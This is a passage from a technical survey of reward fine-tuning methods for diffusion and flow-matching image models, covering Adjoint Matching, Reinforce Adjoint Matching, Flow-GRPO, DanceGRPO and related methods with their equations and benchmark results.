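This objective does not quite produce the reweighted distribution, because u cannot change the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose half the starting noises lead to images with rewards 0 and 1, and the other half to images with rewards 2 and 3. Correct reweighting would make the second group e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the first. But the starting noise still falls into each half equally often, so each group keeps its 50% share. In a sampler without added noise, σ_t is zero, so the correction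 disappears from the step.

Earlier work dealt with this bias by training a second model to choose the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead add so much noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. For a flow-matching model that mixes image and noise in the proportions 1 − t and t, this memoryless noise schedule is

σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t)

The formula gives 198 at t = 0.99, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.02 at t = 0.01, so most of the mixing happens while the state is still nearly pure noise. DDPM, the standard noise-adding sampler for diffusion models, already has this property. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use this schedule for the model to produce the reweighted distribution whatever amount of noise is used to sample from it afterwards. Users can therefore return to the usual noise-free sampler after training.

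### The backward equation and the regression loss

Each update starts by generating trajectories with the current model. The method computes the reward gradient at the finished image, a_0 = ∇r(x_0), and carries it back towards the noise:

a_{t+h} = a_t + h a_t · ∂b/∂x

Here ∂b/∂x is the Jacobian of the pretrained drift. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a_t the lean adjoint. At the optimum, its average over trajectories through x_t is ∇V(x_t). The regression loss is

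Σ_t |u_θ(x_t, t) − σ_t a_t|²

and treats the states and the vectors a_t as constants. Regression on noisy targets learns their average, so a single a_t does not have to be accurate.

Plain backpropagation on the same penalised objective would also differentiate the correction u, which adds terms for how a change in x_t alters later corrections. At the optimum these terms average to zero, because a slight change in a later correction changes the expected reward and the penalty by equal amounts. The lean adjoint omits these terms, so its updates differ from the true gradient before the optimum is reached. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues nevertheless prove that the expected loss has only one stationary point, the optimal correction. The terms that DRaFT-K omits generally do not average to zero at the optimum.

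Adjoint Matching also saves memory, because it stores only the states and vectors and differentiates one step at a time. Gradient checkpointing gives DRaFT a similar saving, so memory is not a reason to prefer either method. As for stability, the backward equation uses only the pretrained network, so training cannot make the Jacobians in it grow. Dropping the extra terms can also reduce the variance. But a long product of Jacobians can still amplify a_t, and computing a_t takes time.

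### Results against DRaFT and ReFL

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own text-to-image flow-matching model with ImageReward as the reward and gave each method roughly the same training time. They multiplied the reward by λ, which plays the role of 1/β. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and diversity is the average distance between images in the feature space of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity. The scores are averages over three training runs, measured on unseen prompts with noise-free sampling.

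| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| Backpropagation with the KL penalty, λ = 12,500 | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

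With λ = 12,500, Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 had nearly the same HPSv2 score, but Adjoint Matching's images were about a third more diverse. DRaFT-40 came close to Adjoint Matching on both measures but had a clearly lower ClipScore. The comparison leaves out ImageReward, the reward used in training, so it shows how well the gains carried over to other measures but not which method raised ImageReward most.

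DRaFT and ReFL have no KL penalty, so their lower diversity partly reflects a different objective. Backpropagation with the KL penalty is a fairer test of the estimator because it uses the same objective, noise schedule and λ as Adjoint Matching. It gained only 1.8 points on HPSv2, while Adjoint Matching gained 6.6. The backpropagation model's high diversity is probably due in part to how little it had moved from the pretrained model.

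### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

Adjoint Matching starts from ∇r(x_0), so it can't train on object counts or file sizes. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (RAM), replace the reward gradient with the identity behind the score-function estimator:

∇_x E[ r(x_0) | x_t = x ] = E[ r(x_0) ∇_x log p(x_0 | x_t = x) | x_t = x ]

A policy-gradient method differentiates a log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Here the derivative is with respect to the noisy state, and it points towards states from which high-reward images are more likely. Computing it requires only the reward's value.

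The probability p(x_0 | x_t) has no closed form, but Bayes' rule gives the gradient of its logarithm. It is the gradient of log p(x_t | x_0), which is Gaussian, minus the gradient of log p_t(x_t), which follows from the network's velocity. For x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, the difference is

∇_x log p(x_0 | x_t) = ((1 − t)/t) [ v(x_t) − (ε − x_0) ]

The term ε − x_0 is the velocity that pretraining would use as the target for this image and this noise. Substituting the formula into the condition for the optimal correction cancels the time-dependent factors, and RAM trains v_θ(x_t) towards

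v_pre(x_t) + r(x_0) [ (ε − x_0) − v_θ(x_t) ]

A positive reward moves the target towards the velocity that leads to this image, and a negative one moves it away. The pretrained velocity v_pre keeps the model from drifting too far.

RAM doesn't need noisy sampling either. Bergmeister and colleagues prove that the optimal fine-tuned process changes how likely each finished image is, but not the distribution of noisy states given that image. RAM can therefore generate an image with any fast sampler, score it once, and add fresh noise to it several times (eight in the experiments).

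RAM's substitute for the reward gradient is exact, but the method makes two other approximations. First, the noisy copies match the states of the current model's own process only at the start of training and at the optimum. Second, RAM omits part of ∇V, because V includes the penalties on the remaining steps and their gradient takes a lot of computation to estimate. The omitted part is zero at the start of training, when the model makes no corrections, and also when the pretrained distribution is Gaussian and the reward is linear. In general, RAM agrees with the KL-penalised optimum only to first order in the reward.

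For stronger rewards, the exact correction to the velocity is the covariance between the reward and the velocity target, averaged over a series of models from the pretrained one to the optimum. RAM uses only the covariance at the end of the series. If rewards vary less there, as they often do once most samples score well, RAM will stop short of the full reweighting. In the experiments, RAM also subtracts the average reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the current batch. This stabilises training but changes the effective weight of the penalty as the model improves.

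Giving up the reward gradient makes the estimate noisier. If the reward is again linear with unit slope, and the pretrained distribution is now a standard Gaussian, the lean adjoint equals ∇V on every trajectory. RAM's estimate has a variance of d + 1 times the squared signal at every noise level, even after subtracting the mean reward at the noisy state. The score-function estimate had the same ratio in the earlier Gaussian example.

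Restoring the omitted penalty gradient would add more noise or require another backward pass. Bergmeister and colleagues compared RAM with estimators that include it on a two-dimensional problem. All of them reproduced the correct distribution, and RAM had the lowest variance. The best of the others needed a backward pass along a stored noisy trajectory.

For images, Bergmeister and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, on a reward for rendering the requested text correctly, and on PickScore. They compared RAM with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow-matching models, and with AWM and DiffusionNFT, which also train on noised copies of finished images. Brackets show the number of updates.

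| Reward | No fine-tuning | Flow-GRPO | AWM | DiffusionNFT | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.64 | 0.95 (over 5,000) | 0.83 (300) | 0.95 (900) | 0.97 (270) |
| Text rendering | 0.56 | 0.92 (1,200) | 0.97 (200) | 0.96 (100) | 0.97 (60) |
| PickScore | 21.79 | 23.31 (over 3,000) | 23.39 (1,000) | 23.29 (1,400) | 23.67 (300) |

RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best scores with 50, 48 and 34 times fewer updates on the three tasks. Both methods used the same number of images per update, so RAM reduced reward queries by the same factors. Each RAM update also took slightly less computation, 0.66 GPU-hours against 0.70 on GenEval. The Flow-GRPO scores come from the Flow-GRPO paper. Bergmeister and colleagues retrained AWM with 48 prompts per update instead of the original 72, and it scored lower than in the AWM paper.

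When trained on GenEval or PickScore, RAM also improved or roughly maintained image quality on separate prompts. Training on text rendering lowered its ImageReward from 0.82 to 0.44. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on that measure, though with less accurate text, while AWM and DiffusionNFT fell below −0.8. Bergmeister and colleagues did not compare RAM with Adjoint Matching on images, even though PickScore has a gradient, so it is still unknown how much RAM loses by ignoring an available gradient.

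### Cheaper methods that keep the reward gradient

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large noise of the memoryless schedule by training with the usual noise-free sampler. The method adds a correction u directly to the pretrained velocity and penalises its size at each moment. Because this penalty is no longer a KL divergence between noisy processes, the correction can still change the images. However, the optimum is no longer exactly the reweighted distribution.

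As before, the method passes the reward gradient back through the pretrained network and trains u to match it. The target's length is proportional to the adjoint's length under a squared penalty, but only to its cube root under a fourth-power penalty, where an adjoint eight times as long produces a correction twice as long. This spreads the corrections more evenly over the steps. The method also computes the adjoint for only the last few steps.

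Guo and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, a flow-matching model with 4 billion parameters, on HPSv2. Coverage in the table measures how much of the pretrained model's distribution the fine-tuned model still reaches.

| Method | HPSv2 | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.290 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 | 24.1 |
| Full adjoint, squared penalty | 0.382 | 0.262 | 345.5 |
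| Last step, squared penalty | 0.413 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
| Last step, sixth-power penalty | 0.470 | 0.139 | 32.2 |

The last-step version with a sixth-power penalty matched ReFL's reward and had about three times the coverage, although its images for the same prompt were no more varied than ReFL's. With a squared penalty, the last-step version is close to DRaFT-1 with a penalty on the velocity change, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the last-step version's higher coverage. Truncation raised the reward and saved time, as it did for DRaFT.

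Truncation mattered more than removing the noise. On SiT-XL/2, a smaller image model, the noisy version scored 0.319 on HPSv2 and the noise-free version scored 0.316 when both used the last ten steps. With all 50 steps, the noisy version scored 0.279 and the noise-free version scored 0.290.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) introduces SQDF, a method that avoids backpropagating through the sampler. The soft Q-function is the expected final reward, minus future penalties, after the sampler chooses the next state x_{t−1}. SQDF estimates this value by predicting a clean image from x_{t−1} in one jump and scoring that image. It then trains the current step using the gradient of this score and a KL penalty.

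The approximation is poor early in sampling, when x_{t−1} could still become many different images. A one-jump prediction is then a blurry average of those images, and the reward of that average differs from the average of the images' rewards. SQDF therefore makes its predictions with a consistency model, a network trained to jump from any noise level to a clean image. SQDF also gives early steps less weight and reuses past samples from a replay buffer to preserve diversity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, compared with 7.10 without the consistency model. Removing the replay buffer raised the score to 8.06 but slightly lowered diversity.

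At the same reward, SQDF generally kept images closer to their prompts and more varied than DRaFT and ReFL did. Another experiment treated the aesthetic score as a black box and trained a differentiable substitute for it on a limited number of queries. SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, compared with 6.63 for a policy gradient with a KL penalty and the same number of queries. Backpropagation through the same kind of substitute reached 7.80, but its average ImageReward was −1.69, compared with 1.14 for SQDF.

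### Reward Score Matching

The methods so far differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V. Lee and colleagues prove that many policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods share one regression loss. Its main term is

E[ C_t |s_θ(x_t) − (s_pre(x_t) + γ_t g_t)|² ]

Here s_θ and s_pre are the fine-tuned and pretrained models' estimates of ∇log p_t, and g_t is a method's estimate of ∇V/β. The weights C_t and γ_t determine how much each step counts. Some methods use a second term to keep the model close to its previous version.

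The theorem covers the reward-gradient methods DRaFT, ReFL, SQDF and Adjoint Matching, as well as the policy-gradient methods DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and several of their variants. DiffusionNFT does not fit the loss exactly.

Lee and colleagues prove that a policy gradient based on complete sampling runs gives an unbiased estimate of the value gradient. The estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the number of continuations sampled from the same state. For a sampler like DDPM, the variance also grows as 1/σ_t² as the step's noise level σ_t shrinks, because small noise barely changes the finished image and it takes many samples to tell which noise raised the reward. Reward gradients computed on one-step guesses of the finished image have low variance but are biased at noisy states.

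A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. On a two-dimensional problem with a known value gradient, Lee and colleagues found that scoring a one-step guess partway through sampling could give a more accurate gradient estimate than scoring complete runs when there were few samples. The guess averages over the remaining randomness, which reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. Subtracting the mean reward also reduced the error without extra computation.

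These findings suggested different changes for the two families. For policy gradients, Lee and colleagues sampled more continuations at the steps that mattered most for the reward. GenEval depends mainly on composition, which the early steps determine, so they concentrated the samples there and reached a score of 0.97 with about a fifth as much training as TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO. The fraction is an estimate because they took TempFlow-GRPO's results from a published figure instead of rerunning it.

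HPSv2.1 scores rose faster when reward-gradient methods used the gradient at the finished image instead of the gradient at the one-step guess and gave early steps more weight. The trade-off between reward and distance from the pretrained model was similar. The new gradient is also approximate, because it omits the Jacobians between the noisy state and the finished image.

### The path-space view

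*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* uses the value gradient, ∇V, to connect two groups of methods that need only reward values. Flow-GRPO and its variants multiply the advantage by the noise the sampler drew, while AWM and DiffusionNFT train on noised copies of finished images. The analysis starts from the probability of whole trajectories. Its main theorem replaces the sampler's noise in the policy gradient with ∇V, which leaves the gradient's average unchanged and lowers its variance. The result holds as long as each update changes the model only slightly.

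The resulting loss has the form

w_1 |Δv|² + w_2 Δv · g_t

where Δv is the change in velocity since the last batch of samples, g_t is an estimate of ∇V, and the weights w_1 and w_2 depend on the step. This form includes DiffusionNFT, which the loss of Lee and colleagues excludes, but no method that differentiates the reward. For AWM and DiffusionNFT, the estimate is

g_t = −((1 − t)/t) A [ (ε − x_0) − v_old(x_t) ]

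where A is the advantage and v_old is the velocity of the model that generated the samples. RAM uses the same expression. The estimate is unbiased if the sampler adds memoryless noise and v_old is the exact average of ε − x_0 at each state. The noise-based estimate of Flow-GRPO becomes unbiased as the steps become very short.

The theorem accounts for the 13.8-fold difference in variance between the stochastic and deterministic estimates, and this difference may explain much of RAM's lead over Flow-GRPO. The paper also introduces an estimate that reduced the variance by a further 67.5%. It averages over all 24 images generated for a prompt, giving more weight to those that could plausibly have produced x_t. In high dimensions, however, the weights can jump from one step to the next, so the version used in training smooths them, which adds some bias.

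Lower variance alone did not speed up training. With the weights implied by the theorem, the AWM-style estimate became unstable and training eventually failed. With weights that stay bounded as t approaches zero, training was much faster than with the noise-based version. Using the group average in DiffusionNFT without its usual stabilising penalty made training steadier but lowered the reward. Changing the weights as well brought the model to a PickScore of 23.52 in 60 GPU-hours, compared with 23.38 in 160 GPU-hours for the original DiffusionNFT. The weights that stabilised the low-variance estimates shifted training toward noisy states, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that policy gradients are least reliable near the end of sampling.

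## Object counts, rendered text and Flow-GRPO: policy gradients on rule-based rewards

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium often fails to follow instructions that a person could check at a glance. On GenEval, it draws the requested number of objects in 50% of images and puts two objects in the requested positions in 24%. A program can check both requirements and the spelling of text in an image, but the result of the check has no useful gradient.

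In early 2025, few developers of large image models trained on such checks. According to *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), production models mostly relied on ReFL or on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. Policy gradients had been unstable at large scale. But the developers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 had just used GRPO to show that reinforcement learning with simple rule-based checks could greatly improve reasoning. In May 2025, *DanceGRPO* and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both adapted GRPO to flow-matching models. *Flow-GRPO* trained directly on counts, positions and spelling.

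### The GenEval and text rewards

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of four apples". An object detector finds the objects in each image and gives each one a confidence score. The program ignores objects with a confidence below 0.3, or below 0.9 for counting prompts, where the detector tends to report too many. It then applies up to three checks:

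- The number of remaining objects must equal the number in the prompt.
- The centres of two objects must lie in the requested direction from each other, separated by a minimum distance that depends on the objects' sizes.
- CLIP must choose the requested colour from a list of 11, after the program has cut out the object and replaced its background with grey.

An image passes only if it shows everything in the prompt correctly. These verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

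The detector and CLIP are differentiable, but each check ends in a threshold, a comparison or a choice. Suppose the prompt asks for four apples and the detector's confidences for them are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the count is three. Raising the last confidence to 0.89 leaves the count at three, while raising it to 0.91 makes the image correct. A developer could train on the sum of the confidences instead, but eight doubtful apples at 0.5 each would then score as well as four certain ones.

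Liu and colleagues gave partial credit during training. For a counting prompt, the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number requested. For prompts about position or colour, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

For text, the prompts have the form 'A sign that says "text"'. A text-recognition program reads the sign, and the reward is

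r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

Here N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the recognised text into the requested text, and N_ref is the number of characters requested. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets a reward of 0.75. Both the recognised characters and the edit distance are discrete, so the reward cannot be differentiated through either step.

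### Adding noise without changing the distribution

A policy gradient needs the probability of each sampling step, and a flow-matching sampler has only one possible next state. Its ordinary step of length h is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h v_θ(x_t, t)

Flow-GRPO replaces this during training with

x_{t−h} = x_t − h [ v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ) ] + σ_t √h ε

The ideal velocity is the average of noise minus image, so x_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t. The new step removes slightly more of that noise than the ordinary one, then adds fresh noise to compensate. The noise in x_t has variance t². If the estimate were exact, the extra removal would lower this variance by about hσ_t², and the fresh noise would raise it by the same amount.

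Liu and colleagues prove the general result with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes over time. In the limit of short steps, the random and deterministic processes have the same distribution of states at every noise level, although individual trajectories differ. With 40 steps, images from the two samplers looked the same.

Each step is now Gaussian, with a known mean and standard deviation σ_t√h, so DDPO's methods apply. The noise level is σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. This has the same form as Adjoint Matching's memoryless schedule, but about a quarter of the variance. In tests on text rendering, a = 0.1 gave too little variety and slowed learning, while a = 1 was no better than 0.7. Much larger values spoiled the images, and the reward fell to zero.

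### The group-relative advantage

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of G images and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the prompt asks for four apples and the four images in a group show 4, 3, 3 and 2. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.177. The advantages are therefore 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to four apples and lowers the probability of the steps that led to two.

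Later in training, the same prompt may give images with 4, 4, 4 and 3 apples. The advantages are then 0.58 for each correct image and −1.73 for the other. That image is off by only one apple, but it is penalized more than the two-apple image in the first group because the standard deviation of the rewards is smaller. If all the images earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

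The choice of prompts therefore matters. In *AdaGRPO*, Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) generated one noise-free image for each candidate prompt and selected prompts by that image's reward. Training on the easiest prompts made performance much worse, and training on the hardest was barely better than training on a random selection. Prompts of medium difficulty gave clear gains.

Bu and colleagues also object that a poor image receives a positive advantage whenever the rest of its group is worse. This is less serious than it sounds, because making that image more likely does raise the expected reward for its prompt. To address it, they add a second advantage, measured against a running average over all prompts. A shared baseline adds noise when prompts differ in difficulty, but their selection rule limits this by choosing prompts whose rewards are close to the average.

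### The loss and the shorter sampler

Flow-GRPO uses the same clipped, importance-weighted loss as DDPO-IS, averaged over all images and steps. It subtracts β times a KL penalty, which for each step equals

(h/2) ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² |v_θ − v_pre|²

With Flow-GRPO's settings, the penalty for the same change in velocity is about nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.5. It therefore restricts the late steps, which determine texture, more than the earlier ones, which determine composition, and this suits rewards for counting and position.

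Generating the images takes much of the computation, so Liu and colleagues used 10 sampling steps in training and 40 in testing. The 10-step images had colour shifts and blurred details, but they only had to be good enough to compare with others in their group. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Using 5 steps gave no consistent further gain.

### Results with and without the KL penalty

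Liu and colleagues fine-tuned low-rank adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 A800 GPUs, with 24 images per group. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above GPT-4o's 0.84. Its score for counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95, for position from 0.24 to 0.99, and for matching colours to two different objects from 0.52 to 0.86.

These runs took a lot of compute. The GenEval run needed over 5,000 updates. If each took 0.70 GPU-hours, as in Bergmeister and colleagues' comparison, the total would be about 3,500 GPU-hours, or six days on 24 GPUs.

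The next table shows how image quality changed on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA is a model that rates visual defects, with higher scores for cleaner images.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
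| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Text accuracy started at 0.59 and PickScore at 21.72. The penalty slowed training but hardly affected the final reward on any task. Without it, training on the rule-based rewards seriously damaged image quality, because an ugly image with four apples scores as high as a beautiful one. PickScore measures appearance, so training on it without the penalty preserved image quality, but different starting noises then produced nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues also compared the learning curves and concluded that stopping early is not a substitute for the penalty.

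The model was trained and tested with the same detector, so a GenEval score of 0.95 may partly reflect images that suit this detector. There is also evidence of real learning. Training on 60 types of object raised the model's score on 20 other types from 0.64 to 0.90, and training on groups of two to four objects raised its accuracy on groups of five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench with different objects and relationships, its score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but its score for number rose only from 0.593 to 0.675.

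Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three other ways of using the same reward values: training on the best image in each group, reward-weighted regression, and DPO on the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO scored highest on both GenEval and PickScore. DPO came second when it regularly generated new images with the updated model.

### How DanceGRPO differs

DanceGRPO uses the same conversion to random sampling and the same type of advantage. Its main differences are in how it generates and uses the images:

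- All images in a group start from the same noise.
- Each update trains on a random 60% of the sampling steps.
- There is no KL penalty by default.
- With several reward models, it normalises each reward separately and adds the advantages.

The policy gradient has no term for the starting noise, so differences in reward that come from it only add variance. When the whole group shares the same starting noise, subtracting the group's average reward removes those differences. In video training, Xue and colleagues found that separate starting noises led to instability and reward hacking.

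They omitted the KL penalty because it made little difference to performance. However, after training, their sample images became similar across different starting noises. Liu and colleagues prevented this loss of variety with the penalty.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, while ReFL reached 0.357 and DDPO reached 0.297. A policy gradient can therefore match a reward gradient on a differentiable reward. However, these final scores don't reflect training speed, and DanceGRPO was much slower than ReFL in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

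Xue and colleagues replaced the HPSv2.1 score with a reward of 1 if the score was above 0.28 and 0 otherwise. DanceGRPO also learned from this reward, which has no usable gradient.

On FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv2.1 alone produced oily-looking images and lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, partly made up for the missing penalty. GenEval rose to 0.687, though HPSv2.1 improved less than when it was the only reward.

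For video, Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on 64 H800 GPUs. Under the reward model used in training, the visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. Human artists also preferred the trained model's videos. One reason to use a policy gradient here is that ReFL has to backpropagate through the reward model, which takes a lot of memory for video.

### Which step deserves the credit?

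*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage has the same value at every step. If an image earns a high reward, training reinforces all of its steps, including any that made it worse. These errors average out over many images, so they add variance to the gradient estimate but do not bias it. In the earlier Gaussian example with a separate parameter for each step, ten steps give about ten times the variance of an estimate that credits each step only with its own effect.

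Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, measured those individual effects. They took each intermediate state, completed the image from there without further noise, and scored it. The reward often rose and fell several times within one trajectory. Their method, TP-GRPO, uses the change from one state to the next as the step's reward:

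r_t = R(completion from x_{t−1}) − R(completion from x_t)

These rewards add up to the final reward minus the reward of the noise-free image from the same starting noise. The rewards of the noise-free completions estimate the value function, which DPOK learned with a separate network. These estimates are approximate because the reward of one noise-free completion can differ from the average reward of the noisy ones.

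TP-GRPO gives extra credit to turning points, where a step brings the reward back in line with the trajectory's overall direction. Suppose the completions score 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 in order. The first step lowered the reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.05. The second step is a turning point, so its reward becomes the total gain from that step through the end, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

With PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, TP-GRPO took only about 700 updates to reach the score Flow-GRPO had at update 2,300. However, TP-GRPO scores 11 images for each ten-step trajectory instead of one, so it needed about three times as many reward queries to get there. It was still ahead after equal training time. The method therefore makes sense when the reward is a fast program, but not when each query is slow or expensive.

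Final scores on the rule-based rewards rose only slightly. In Tong and colleagues' own runs, the better of two TP-GRPO variants raised GenEval from 0.967 to 0.973, text accuracy from 0.958 to 0.972 and PickScore from 24.02 to 24.73.

Training on fewer steps can also help. TP-GRPO did slightly better when it added noise to only 8 of the 10 steps, but much worse with 4. Xue and colleagues found that the first 30% of steps contributed most to learning, although training on those alone was worse than training on all the steps.

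### Reusing good samples

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round of updates, so a rare success on a difficult prompt influences training only briefly. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best trajectory from each group in a replay buffer. For some prompts, a later group then combines one stored trajectory with G − 1 new ones.

The stored trajectory came from an older model, so it needs an importance weight. Putting this weight into each step's ratio caused clipping to remove over 40% of the stored samples. OP-GRPO instead multiplies the loss for the whole trajectory by the trajectory's probability under the current sampling model divided by its probability under the older one. Each step's ratio then reflects only the latest updates, and clipping removes 11.8% of the stored samples.

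The weights are unreliable near the end of sampling, where σ_t is close to zero and a tiny change in the mean greatly changes a step's probability. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the early part of a stored trajectory and regenerates the last steps with the current model. Without either the trajectory weight or this replacement, training became unstable.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OP-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.88 after 1,020 updates, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Across three image tasks, it needed on average 34.2% as many updates to reach Flow-GRPO's final performance. The two methods' best GenEval scores were almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95. On text rendering with the video model Wan2.1, OP-GRPO needed 30.1% of the training time.

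The weight corrects only for the change of model, not for storing the best image of each group instead of a random one, so the corrected update is biased, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The method therefore favours past successes more than an exact policy gradient would, which may be part of why it learns quickly. When stored samples made up 25% of the data, training was faster but sometimes diverged.

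### Use in released models

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in research around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, including work on video, speech and 3D generation. Technical reports show that developers have also used these methods to train released models, sometimes together with reward gradients.

Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with over 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. After pretraining, Tencent trained the model with DPO and then with MixGRPO, a policy-gradient method that adds noise in only some of the sampling steps. It then applied SRPO, a reward-gradient method, and a further method called ReDA.

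The LongCat developers introduced MPO, a variant of GRPO, for their family of models. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), MPO removes the need to synchronise groups of samples, a requirement that limits training speed at large scale.

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as GRPO-based. Its background section presents Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, neither of which needs a reward gradient. The rewards come from vision-language models that write out their reasoning before scoring an image from 1 to 5. When they score how well an image matches the prompt, they first check that it shows the right objects in the right number, and an image that fails this check can receive only a low score. The final score is an average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities, so it varies smoothly, but the written reasoning before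 it would block a gradient.

Xu and colleagues trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, then combined the two by training a single model to match their velocities. This last stage needs no reward model. The combined model scored 57.84 on Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.61 points more than the base model. Its Elo rating, which is based on direct comparisons between models, rose by 78 points for generation and 93 for editing.

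In this training, using classifier-free guidance both to generate the samples and to compute the loss eventually made the images collapse. Without guidance in either step, the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of the world. Xu and colleagues therefore used guidance only to generate the samples.

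## Training on finished samples: replacing step probabilities with the denoising loss

Flow-GRPO has to add noise to a noise-free sampler, store the intermediate states and compute the probability of each step. Reward-weighted regression avoids these steps by training on finished images with the ordinary denoising loss, but it only teaches the model to imitate good images, not to avoid bad ones. Several methods published since September 2025 combine the two approaches. They give finished images positive and negative advantages, as a policy gradient does, and use the denoising loss in place of step probabilities.

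### The denoising loss as a log-likelihood

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, treat the whole image as a single action. Their method, AWM, replaces the image's intractable log-likelihood with an ELBO:

log p_θ(x_0) ≈ −E[ w(t) |v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)|² ]

Here x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε is the finished image with fresh noise added, and the average is over noise levels t and noise ε. The weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t gives the actual bound, up to a constant. AWM uses w(t) = 1 instead, which worked better.

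If L is this weighted loss, the importance weight for an image is exp(L_old − L_θ). A loss that falls from 0.50 to 0.45 gives an importance weight of about 1.05. AWM computes both losses with the same noise and noise levels, which cancels much of the random error in their difference.

Immediately after sampling, the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1. The update then lowers the denoising loss on images with a positive advantage and raises it on images with a negative one. AWM keeps only the finished images, so they can come from any sampler. It trains at only four noise levels per image, however many steps the sampler took.

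### DDPO as score matching with noisy targets

DDPO raises or lowers the probability of a step from x_t to a slightly cleaner state x_s. Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that, apart from discretisation error, maximising this probability is a form of denoising score matching, the regression used in pretraining. The target at x_t comes from the noisy state x_s, whereas in pretraining it comes from the clean image x_0.

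Both targets have the same average, ∇log p_t(x_t). But x_s contains noise of its own, which adds dκ to the target's total variance, where d is the number of coordinates and

κ = (1 − t)² s² / ( t² [ t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)² ] )

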